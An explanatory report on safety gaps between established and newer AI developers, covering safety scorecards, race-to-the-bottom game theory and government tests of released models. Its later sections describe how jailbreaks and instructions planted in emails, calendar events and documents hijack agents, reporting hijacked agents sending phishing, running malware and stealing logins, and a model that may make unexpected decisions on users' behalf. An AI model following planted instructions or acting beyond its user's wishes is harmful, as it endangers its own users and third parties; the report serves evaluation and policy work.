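# Safety gaps between established and newer AI developers, and whether they cause a race to the bottom

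## What counts as a safety gap, a new entrant and a race to the bottom

A safety gap is a difference between AI developers in testing, safeguards, security, governance or disclosure for models of similar capability. Anthropic released the American model Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 with a *System Card* (2026) of more than 190 pages. It includes tests for help with biological and chemical weapons, skill at cyberattacks and misbehaviour by the model itself, and a British government institute ran some of these tests. Eight days earlier, Moonshot AI had published the launch post for its Chinese model, *Kimi K3* (2026), which contained 35 rows of capability benchmarks but no safety tests. Moonshot AI promised to release the model for download by 27 July.

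Differences of this kind matter to anyone whom the less careful company's model could harm. They may also weaken safety elsewhere, because a company that spends weeks on testing can fall behind one that does not, and may then cut its own precautions to keep up. In a race to the bottom, each developer lowers its precautions because rivals have lowered theirs, or because it expects them to. The industry has worried about this for years. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

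The contrast between the two July releases needs some care because Moonshot AI may have run safety tests that its launch post doesn't mention. The company also published a technical report with the model in late July, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The launch post does include one behavioral flaw, which is that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf.

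The models compared should also have similar capability. K3 meets this condition fairly well on general benchmarks: *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) places it above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of professional work and second only to Claude Fable 5 on another. It is weaker at cyberattacks. Two government bodies that test advanced models, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. A developer whose model can do less damage in some field has less to guard against there, so any comparison of precautions should match models on the relevant dangerous skill rather than on general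 capability. K3 still poses some risk, however, since it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

### Established and newer developers

"Established developers" means Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies that have led in both model capability and published safety practice. "Newer developers", or new entrants, began building similarly capable models later. Meta and Alibaba fit neither term because both were large internet companies long before they trained such models.

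| Developer | Founded | Home | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind; part of Google since 2014 | UK and US | Established |
| OpenAI | 2015 | US | Established |
| Anthropic | 2021 | US | Established |
| Z.ai | 2019, as Zhipu AI | China | Newer |
| xAI | 2023 | US | Newer |
| Mistral | 2023 | France | Newer |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | China | Newer |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | China | Newer |
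| Alibaba | 1999 | China | Old company, named separately |
| Meta | 2004, as Facebook | US | Old company, named separately |

"New" is a rough label, based on when a company began to build frontier-class models rather than on its age. Z.ai counts as new but is two years older than Anthropic. Older companies do not always have higher safety standards. Anthropic was itself a new entrant in 2021, and five years later it has the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies. Meta and Alibaba's cloud business, both much older than Anthropic, received lower grades than all three established developers.

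### What a developer can do before and after release

The work starts with dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could help with harms such as a cyberattack, a weapon or a covert influence campaign. Testers often switch off the model's protections, because refusals would hide what it can do. The most demanding version is an uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm.

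A company's safety framework is its published policy for turning test results into decisions. It covers which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what the company does when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy requires stronger protection. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model crosses the lower threshold, so it treats Opus 5 as though it does. It judges that Opus 5 does not cross the higher one.

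For a model above the lower threshold, the company applies these protections: classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, controls on who may be exempt from that screening, rewards for people who report weaknesses, intelligence on hostile users, and a plan for responding rapidly to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Safeguards are measures that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests, including refusal training, filters and account monitoring. Developers also protect a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, because anyone who steals a copy of them has the model.

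The public learns about most of this from the system card (or model card), which a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards. Outside testing provides some check on these reports. The Future of Life Institute distinguishes between experts reviewing the developer's own evaluations and experts getting access to the model before release to run their own. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house, and UK AISI contributed tests of cyber skill and of alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend).

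### What open weights change

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. DeepSeek did so with R1 on 20 January 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* describes the model's licence as allowing free reproduction and broad reuse. After an open-weights release, the developer cannot monitor how people use the model or withdraw it.

Most of Anthropic's protections depend on the model running on computers that the developer controls or supervises. A classifier can only screen traffic that passes through it, and exemptions from screening are irrelevant without screening. A patch for a new jailbreak does not reach copies that people have already downloaded, and guarding weights against theft is pointless once they are public. Downloaded weights retain what the model learned in training, chiefly a tendency to refuse, but a downloader can weaken that tendency by training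 the model further. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, examined K3 both on Moonshot AI's own service, with the company's filter active, and on another firm's computers, using the official weights without such a filter.

Two things reduce the risk of releasing K3 openly. Few people can run a model of its size at home, since Moonshot AI recommends clusters of 64 or more specialised processors, though they can rent access from a firm that runs it. Outsiders can also test an open model without asking permission, whereas they can't freely examine the inner workings of a closed one. Still, nearly all precautions for an open model have to be taken before publication, so missing pre-release tests matter more for K3 than for a model its maker could later restrict.

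### Three claims that need different evidence

People who argue that newcomers make AI less safe usually claim that a safety gap exists, that being new causes it, and that it makes the more careful developers lower their standards. Any of these claims can be true while another is false.

Establishing whether a safety gap exists requires measuring several developers the same way, for instance by putting the same harmful requests to each model or applying the same checklist to each company's documents. Documents are weaker evidence because companies choose what to disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights. The contrast between Opus 5 and K3 has the same weakness.

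The claim about newness asks for more. Ideally one would compare companies that differ in age and in little else, or follow a single company as it grows older. In practice newer developers differ from established ones in several other respects, and any of these confounders could produce a gap without help from youth:

- **Company size.** Testing takes staff and money, and a smaller firm has less of both. Size cannot be the whole story, given where Meta and Alibaba stand.
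- **Country.** Chinese firms answer to different regulators and have different habits of disclosure, enough that the Future of Life Institute gives its graders a separate account of Chinese rules. Yet its three failing grades went to one company each in the United States, China and Europe.
- **Open release.** A developer that publishes weights gives up many safeguards by that act, whatever its age.
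- **Distance from the frontier.** A model that trails the leaders may warrant less testing. Anthropic reasons this way about its own products: it may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the Future of Life Institute chose its companies in April 2026.

With only ten companies and at least four rival explanations, no statistical method can separate the explanations. An argument that newness explains the gap has to rely on reasons why a young firm would behave differently, and on the histories of individual companies.

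Showing that the gap leads careful developers to lower their standards requires evidence from more than one date. A less careful rival must gain ground, a more careful company must then relax its rules, and there must be some evidence that the rival was the reason. Company policies occasionally provide that evidence. A competitor clause is a provision in a safety framework that lets a company relax its own requirements based on what its competitors do. Reasoning from marginal risk can have a similar effect. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline. If the baseline is what rivals' models already make possible, one careless release makes every later one appear less risky.

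The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases with conditions about competitors. Whether newcomers play a part depends on which competitors the companies are reacting to. If Anthropic loosens a rule because of OpenAI, the race is among established developers and doesn't involve newcomers. Standards can also fall across an industry without any company reacting to another, for a shared reason such as a change in government policy or tests that turned out not to work.

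### How a race to the bottom works, and how a gap can persist without one

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, describes how a race to the bottom can happen. Several companies are working on a similar system, and coming first is worth more than coming second. One company cuts its spending on safety to move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to cut too. Once they all have, they are in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if none made the cuts, but each believes that making them is in its own interest. In the paper's terms, a company "cooperates" if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development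 and "defects" if it lets that level slip. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete as hard as they like on everything else.

In an example with made-up numbers, developers A and B each choose to be careful or hasty. If both are careful, each earns 3. A hasty developer earns 1 more because it ships sooner, while its rival loses customers and earns 2 less.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
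|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **A is hasty** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being hasty and 3 by being careful. If B is hasty, A gets 2 by being hasty and 1 by being careful. Haste is better for A either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both are hasty and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they'd each get by both being careful. Askell and colleagues require only that haste be the better choice given what each company expects the other to do, so expectations about rivals can be enough to start a race.

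A race can trap companies and still benefit the public, as a price war does by lowering prices for customers. Haste with AI is different because much of the harm may fall on people who are neither buyers nor sellers, and the table omits them. It also matters when the harm reaches the companies. In the simulated race of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two unsafe players each earn 2.0 per round and two safe players each earn only 1.0, so haste appears to benefit both players until the end, when accumulated risk can wipe out everything a company has earned.

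Now suppose that A sells mainly to hospitals and banks, and that haste would cost it 2 in cancelled contracts. A still gains 1 from shipping sooner, so haste leaves it 1 worse off. If B is careful, A earns 3 by being careful and 2 by being hasty. If B is hasty, A earns 1 by being careful and 0 by being hasty. A therefore stays careful whatever B does. B's payoffs haven't changed, so B stays hasty, and the result is a stable safety gap in which A earns 1 and B earns 4. A has lost two thirds of its earnings to a less careful rival, but it would earn even less by becoming hasty too. Complaints from careful companies about careless competitors are therefore weak evidence of a race, since A would complain just as loudly whether or not there was one.

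Askell and colleagues point out that a race is also less likely where being first brings little advantage. The larger a front-runner's lead, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that, in a formal model of development speed, the company behind can race while the leader pauses. A careless newcomer may therefore have no effect on other developers' safety standards if it is far behind the frontier, but might lower them if it is only a few months behind. This is why K3's closeness to the leading models on general benchmarks matters, despite its weakness at cyberattacks.

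There can also be a race to the top, in which one developer's higher standard leads others to raise theirs, perhaps because customers come to expect it. If B's customers also began to cancel contracts over skipped tests, at the same cost of 2, care would become the better choice for both companies and each would earn 3. The law can also impose such a cost. Drug companies rarely race to the bottom on safety, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) attributes this to approval rules, liability and buyers who prefer proven medicines, restraints it found largely missing in AI.

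## Expert scorecards of company safety practice

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. The July 2026 edition is the fourth and covers nine companies, but not Moonshot AI.

### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

For the July edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. They used company documents, benchmark results, news reports and answers to a 35-question survey, stopped collecting on 3 June 2026, and sorted the evidence into six domains. Seven outside reviewers then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise.

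The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores, so governance, with four indicators, counts as much as information sharing, with ten. An A is worth 4.0 points, a C 2.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0. Reviewers grade against a fixed standard rather than on a curve, so every company could earn an A, but none scored above a C+.

| Developer | Founded | Score | Grade |
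|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 2004 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1999 (Alibaba) | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 2023 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 2023 | 0.33 | F |

The three established developers average 2.32 and the other six average 0.75. Google DeepMind, the lowest scorer of the three, is 0.69 points ahead of Meta, the highest scorer of the six. Among those six, the four newer developers average 0.58, about half the average of Meta and Alibaba Cloud.

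Part of this gap comes from how the groups are defined. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind count as established partly because they have led in published safety practice, so a scorecard that rewards such practice is bound to rank them near the top. The averages measure the size of their lead but don't show that being established makes a company careful. Grouping companies by founding date is a fairer test, because founding dates don't depend on safety records.

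### Does a company's age explain its score?

The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, are the three youngest. Their scores average 0.48, compared with 1.67 for the six older companies. If the scores were unrelated to age, the three youngest would have a 1 in 84 chance of filling the bottom three places.

Among the six older companies, however, the youngest, Anthropic, has the highest score, and the oldest, Alibaba, has the lowest. Across all nine companies, the rank correlation between age and score is about 0.5, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. With so few companies, statisticians usually treat a correlation as more than chance only if it reaches about 0.7.

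The one-in-84 figure also overstates the strength of the pattern, because 2023 is a cut-off one would pick after seeing the scores. If the young group instead includes every company founded since 2019, it adds Z.ai and Anthropic and averages 1.00, against 1.62 for the four older companies. Without Anthropic, the young group's average would drop to 0.58. The scores need no statistical test to describe these nine companies in mid-2026, but a result that depends this heavily on one company is a poor basis for predicting how the next new company will behave.

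The link with age looks weaker still in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published that December. xAI came fourth of eight companies with 1.17 and DeepSeek came seventh with 1.02. Mistral was not included. xAI and DeepSeek, both founded in 2023, averaged about 1.10, slightly more than the 1.04 averaged by Meta and Alibaba Cloud. Over the next six months, xAI lost 0.52 points and fell to seventh place, DeepSeek lost 0.55, and Meta gained 0.22 and rose from sixth to fourth. The young companies were at the bottom in July because of something that changed, or that reviewers learned, during those six months, and their founding dates can't explain that.

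The leaders' scores hardly changed over the same period, Anthropic's by 0.01 and Google DeepMind's by 0.07, so the gap grew mainly because most of the lower-scoring companies' scores fell. The institute's December announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), had already described a "growing divide". If careless companies were causing careful ones to lower their standards, one would expect the leaders' scores to fall too. They did not fall by much overall, although Anthropic and OpenAI both went from a B to a C+ in risk assessment. This is only weak evidence against a race to the bottom, because six months is a short time and the two editions differ somewhat. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and the panel shrank from eight reviewers to seven.

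The domain grades suggest why xAI and Meta changed places. xAI's grades fell most in governance, from D to F, and in information sharing, from C to D. Both grades depend heavily on what a company discloses. xAI also did not return the institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition. Meta improved in four domains graded largely on documents, but it dropped from D+ to D- in current harms, where reviewers look more at how products behave.

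### Two other scorecards

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, judges companies by their safety frameworks alone. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The researchers deliberately set a high standard, and the median company scored 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%.

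In SaferAI's ratings of company safety frameworks, Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta's framework describes threat scenarios more concretely and commits it to more monitoring after release. AI Lab Watch, a rating project that considers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. SaferAI discloses a possible conflict of interest, as it helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

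xAI scored 16%. It matched Google DeepMind on identifying risks and on analysing them, and it did better on governance, with 16% against 11%. It fell behind on risk treatment, which covers safeguards and security, where it scored 5% and Google DeepMind 27%. On paper, then, xAI's weakness is in what it promises to do about a risk once it has found one.

SaferAI could not score any other newer developer on the Future of Life Institute's list because none had published a framework. Mistral and Z.ai had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one, while DeepSeek had made no such promise. Leaving these companies out makes newer developers look better as a group than they would if a missing framework counted as zero. SaferAI also scored several older companies that the AI Safety Index leaves out. Nvidia, founded thirty years before xAI, also scored 16%, and Amazon and Microsoft each scored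 18%. xAI therefore looks fairly ordinary among companies that have published a framework.

It had not always done so. When SaferAI released its first ratings in October 2024, Chow (2024) reported that xAI, then about a year old, was the worst of the companies rated. A company improving as it ages would support the argument about newness, but SaferAI had changed its method in the meantime. It based the first ratings on all of a company's public documents and the later ones only on the company's framework. The 2025 scores are also out of date, because Anthropic replaced its graded policy in February 2026 and SaferAI updated its ratings that July.

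The Foundation Model Transparency Index instead measures how much companies disclose about their models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), checked 13 companies against 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney shared last place with 14. Mistral was also in the bottom group. DeepSeek was in the middle group, along with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba.

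| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Wan and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st of 9 | 34% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 2nd | 33% | Middle group |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd | 20% | Middle group (as Google) |
| Meta | 4th | 21% | Middle group |
| Z.ai | 5th | No framework | Not scored |
| Alibaba | 6th | No framework | Middle group |
| xAI | 7th | 16% | Bottom group |
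| DeepSeek | 8th | No framework | Middle group |
| Mistral | 9th | No framework | Bottom group |

xAI is below every established developer on all three scorecards, and Mistral is at or near the bottom of the two that include it. The order in between is less settled. Meta is either well behind Google DeepMind or level with it, and DeepSeek either fails or sits in the same group as the leaders.

DeepSeek's better showing on transparency is consistent with its F, because most of the 100 indicators have little to do with safety. Thirty-four concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, and Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most three of those 34 points. A company also earns a point for releasing its model's weights.

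The three scorecards' agreement on xAI and Mistral is weaker evidence than three independent assessments would be, because all three rely mainly on the same public documents. The Future of Life Institute also uses SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence for its safety frameworks domain, though its own reviewers decide the grades.

Mistral's transparency score fell by 37 points between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's fell by 5. Part of each drop reflects a harder test, because the researchers had replaced or rewritten most of the indicators. But both companies faced the same test and both had stopped filing their own reports, so neither change explains why Mistral fell so much further. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, attributes such differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.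 That explanation also fits the AI Safety Index, where Anthropic and xAI have very different scores despite being only two years apart in age.

### Grading what companies disclose

The July domain grades give a rough idea of how far low scores in the index reflect a lack of disclosure rather than careless safety practice. The averages below are calculated from letter grades converted to points, so differences of less than about 0.1 mean little.

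| Domain | What reviewers consider | Established three | Other six | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Dangerous-capability tests, in-house and by outsiders | 2.30 | 0.33 | 1.97 |
| Information sharing | Openness with the public and governments | 2.90 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers | 2.23 | 0.33 | 1.90 |
| Safety frameworks | Published policies on dangerous capabilities | 2.33 | 0.68 | 1.65 |
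| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | 2.23 | 0.80 | 1.43 |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling far more capable AI | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.20 |

The gap is narrowest in existential safety only because every company scores badly there. No established developer scored above a D+, and all six of the other companies received an F.

The smaller gap in current harms is more informative, because reviewers rely more on how released products behave. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both earn a C- in this domain, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although both received an F for risk assessment. Their models seem to behave better than one would expect from their paperwork. xAI and Mistral, however, fail this domain too. A gap of 1.43 is still large, so differences in disclosure probably account for some of the measured safety gap, but not all of it.

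Errors in document-based grading tend to exaggerate the differences between companies. A company that publishes nothing gets the lowest grade, so if the grade is wrong, its real practice must be better. A company with impressive documents can do less than they promise. For instance, xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it then released Grok 4 without a model card. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Another weakness of SaferAI's method is that it checks whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good, so a company could set a capability threshold too high to catch anything dangerous and still score well.

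Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat a lack of information. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

Not disclosing precautions is still a kind of failing, because outsiders can't check them. The scorecards are quite strong evidence that newer developers disclose less, but weaker evidence that they take fewer precautions internally.

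### Survey answers, reviewers and the publisher

The five companies that returned the July survey have the five highest scores, averaging 1.83. The four that did not, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, average 0.58. Whether a company answered the survey predicts its rank at least as well as its age does. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or companies that answer may get credit for practices they don't otherwise publish, since the survey covers topics such as whistleblowing rules and outside testing.

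The institute also counts answering its survey as one of the ten information-sharing indicators. If all indicators within a domain had equal weight, going from an F to an A on this one would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score. That would lift xAI from an F to a D-, but it is much smaller than the 1.56-point gap between the established developers and the rest.

Each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters, so the weights are unknown. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is too small to mean anything, and the order of the three failing companies may mean just as little. The gap between the established developers and everyone else is probably too large for different weights to erase.

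The publisher's own views are a separate worry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. One indicator rewards companies for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. A company whose leaders think such fears are overblown, as Mistral's do, therefore loses marks for its opinions as well as its practices.

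This outlook probably lowers everyone's grades more than it favours the established developers. Existential safety is the domain closest to the institute's campaigning, and leaving it out widens the gap between the established three and the other six from 1.68 to 1.78 grade points.

Mistral objects on other grounds, telling Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which let businesses build their own safety controls. It has a point about some indicators. One, for example, measures whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by training the model further. No company can prevent this once the weights are public. But a developer of open models can still publish a safety framework and test for dangerous capabilities before release. Mistral was also in the bottom group for transparency when Wan and colleagues scored its Medium 3, whose weights it had not made public.

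China's legal system skews the comparison for Chinese companies in both directions. They make fewer of the voluntary pledges that scorecards reward, perhaps partly because of what their regulators expect. Yet in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute said that binding Chinese rules gave them stronger baseline accountability than Western companies on some indicators. In July it added that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflected those rules rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. If so, Z.ai may rank above xAI and Mistral more because of Chinese law than because of its own choices.

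## Tests of released models

A scorecard's readers can't easily tell a careless company from one that publishes little about its safety work. Tests of released models help because they don't depend on what the developer has published. A tester sends a model harmful requests and counts how often it complies. These tests cover only safeguards, so they don't show whether a company looked for dangerous capabilities before release or how well it protects its weights from theft.

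### How a safeguard test works

A tester starts with a set of requests that a safe model should refuse. The cyberattack set in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) has 30 requests. Each has a clearly malicious purpose, because defenders also have good reasons to ask how attacks work. The tester gives the model each request in plain words and then again with a jailbreak. A grader judges each answer, and the share judged harmful is the model's rate of harmful compliance. If a model gives harmful answers to 3 of the 30 plain requests and 18 of the 30 jailbroken ones, its rate is 10% without the jailbreak and 60% with it.

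A low rate of unsafe answers to plain requests is a poor guide to the rate when requests are jailbroken. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 264 requests from 11 categories of harm. Plain requests about violent crime drew unsafe answers 1.6% of the time, the lowest rate of any category. Jailbreaks raised the rate to 16.7%, the largest increase of any category.

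The grader is usually another language model, because a large test produces more answers than people can read. Many answers are neither a clean refusal nor real help, so the grader needs rules for scoring them. Maple and colleagues give each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how far it helps someone carry it out. In most categories a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation, so usable instructions count as a violation even with a stern warning attached. CAISI also measures how much relevant detail an answer contains, since a jailbroken model may stop refusing and still produce nothing useful.

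Testers can use fixed or adaptive attacks. A fixed attack takes the same form for every model, which makes results easy to compare, but a developer can train its model to recognise well-known attacks. In an adaptive attack, a person or program keeps revising the attack based on the model's responses. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but the result depends on how long the tester keeps trying.

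With an open-weights model, the tester also has to choose between the company's service, which may add filters, and a downloaded copy, which comes without them. Ordinary customers mostly use the service, but someone with harmful plans can pick whichever has weaker safeguards. As CAISI points out, even a test of the downloaded copy understates the danger if it relies on prompts alone, because prompting leaves the model's refusal training intact.

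Agent hijacking needs a different kind of test. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. The tester gives the agent a harmless request, plants a malicious instruction in material it will read, and counts how often it follows that instruction. A developer that cares only about its customers has more reason to prevent hijacking than jailbreaks, because hijacking endangers the agent's own user, while jailbreaks mostly endanger other people.

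### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. CAISI describes R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

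Agents based on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those based on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The ratio alone doesn't show how often agents followed such instructions. If the rate for US models was 1%, the rate for R1-0528 would be 12%, but if it was 8%, the rate for R1-0528 would be 96%.

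An 86-point difference in compliance is hard to attribute to grading errors. But it somewhat overstates the difference in danger, because the DeepSeek models were less capable. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

CAISI's results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in July 2026, are more mixed. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weights model at its release and about as capable as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model six months older. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against it. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

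GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking well. CAISI drew on a set of 31 public attacks and hid them in emails, calendar events and documents, but none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. This system appeared to need more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than other open-weights models, but fewer than it needed for the closed American models.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were weaker in two other areas. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. It also refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI had it build working attacks on software flaws. Unlike the 30 requests, these tasks included no stated malicious purpose, so the safeguards seem to depend heavily on whether users reveal harmful intent.

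UK AISI and CAISI found the same weakness in Kimi K3 later that month. K3 is also better at building such attacks, scoring 32% on the exploit-building benchmark compared with GLM-5.2's 24%. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, which the strongest models achieved in 20 of 41 tasks on average. The agencies had switched off the outer safeguards of the closed American models, so their assessment doesn't show how those safeguards would have handled the same tasks.

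The safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 did include that comparison, but CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their makers' filters on, and ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no added filters. It warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results. This is a fair test of what an attacker can obtain, but it can't separate how well Z.ai trained its model from the effect of releasing the weights.

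CAISI is also part of the US Department of Commerce, and a presidential action plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. In CAISI's announcement of the DeepSeek results, the Commerce Secretary called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI therefore has an incentive to choose tests on which American models do well. Its favourable findings on GLM-5.2 suggest that politics does not determine its results, and a British agency shares responsibility for the K3 assessment. Still, a gap that appeared only in CAISI's tests would deserve less trust than one others had reproduced.

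### Results that narrow or reverse the gap

A research institute in Qatar reproduced part of it. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests in English on 121 models, including jailbreak tests with both fixed and adaptive attacks. The table shows scores out of 100 for some of its 20 highest-ranked models, and higher is better in every column. "Safety alignment" covers recognising and declining harmful content across many sets of requests. The last column shows how well a model avoids refusing harmless requests.

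| Model | Developer | Weights | Jailbreak resistance | Safety alignment | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | Open | 99.5 | 85.6 | 79.6 |
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 98.5 | 97.0 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | Open | 91.9 | 98.2 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | 90.2 | 95.6 | 87.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | Closed | 78.1 | 88.0 | 88.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | Open | 73.6 | 97.4 | 85.3 |
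| Grok 4 | xAI | Closed | 73.2 | 97.0 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | Closed | 70.3 | 93.2 | 94.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 51.8 | 97.4 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | 51.4 | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | Open | 47.8 | 94.1 | 94.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 is again far behind Anthropic's models and GPT-5 on jailbreaks. But it is level with Claude 4.5 on safety alignment, so it is weak mainly when attacked. GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in 2024, scores almost the same as R1 on both measures, so an established developer's model had the same weakness.

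Qwen scored one point higher than Claude on resisting jailbreaks, a difference too small to matter, and Claude scored 11 points higher on safety alignment. But the jailbreak result shows that a Chinese model with public weights can match the best American model at resisting this set of attacks.

Maple and colleagues found little sign that newer developers' models are easier to jailbreak. They tested only open-weights models, partly because the terms of closed services may forbid jailbreaking. Across all eight models, jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Google's Gemma 4 31B gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak attempts than to plain requests. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B rose slightly, by 3.3 percentage points.

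These figures measure how much the rate of unsafe answers changes under attack, so they don't rank the models by safety. A model whose rate rises from 2% to 12% has a gap of 10 points, and one whose rate falls from 30% to 28% has a gap of minus 2, although the second gives unsafe answers more than twice as often under attack. Maple and colleagues can't yet explain the negative gaps. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the grader may have missed harm in oddly formatted answers.

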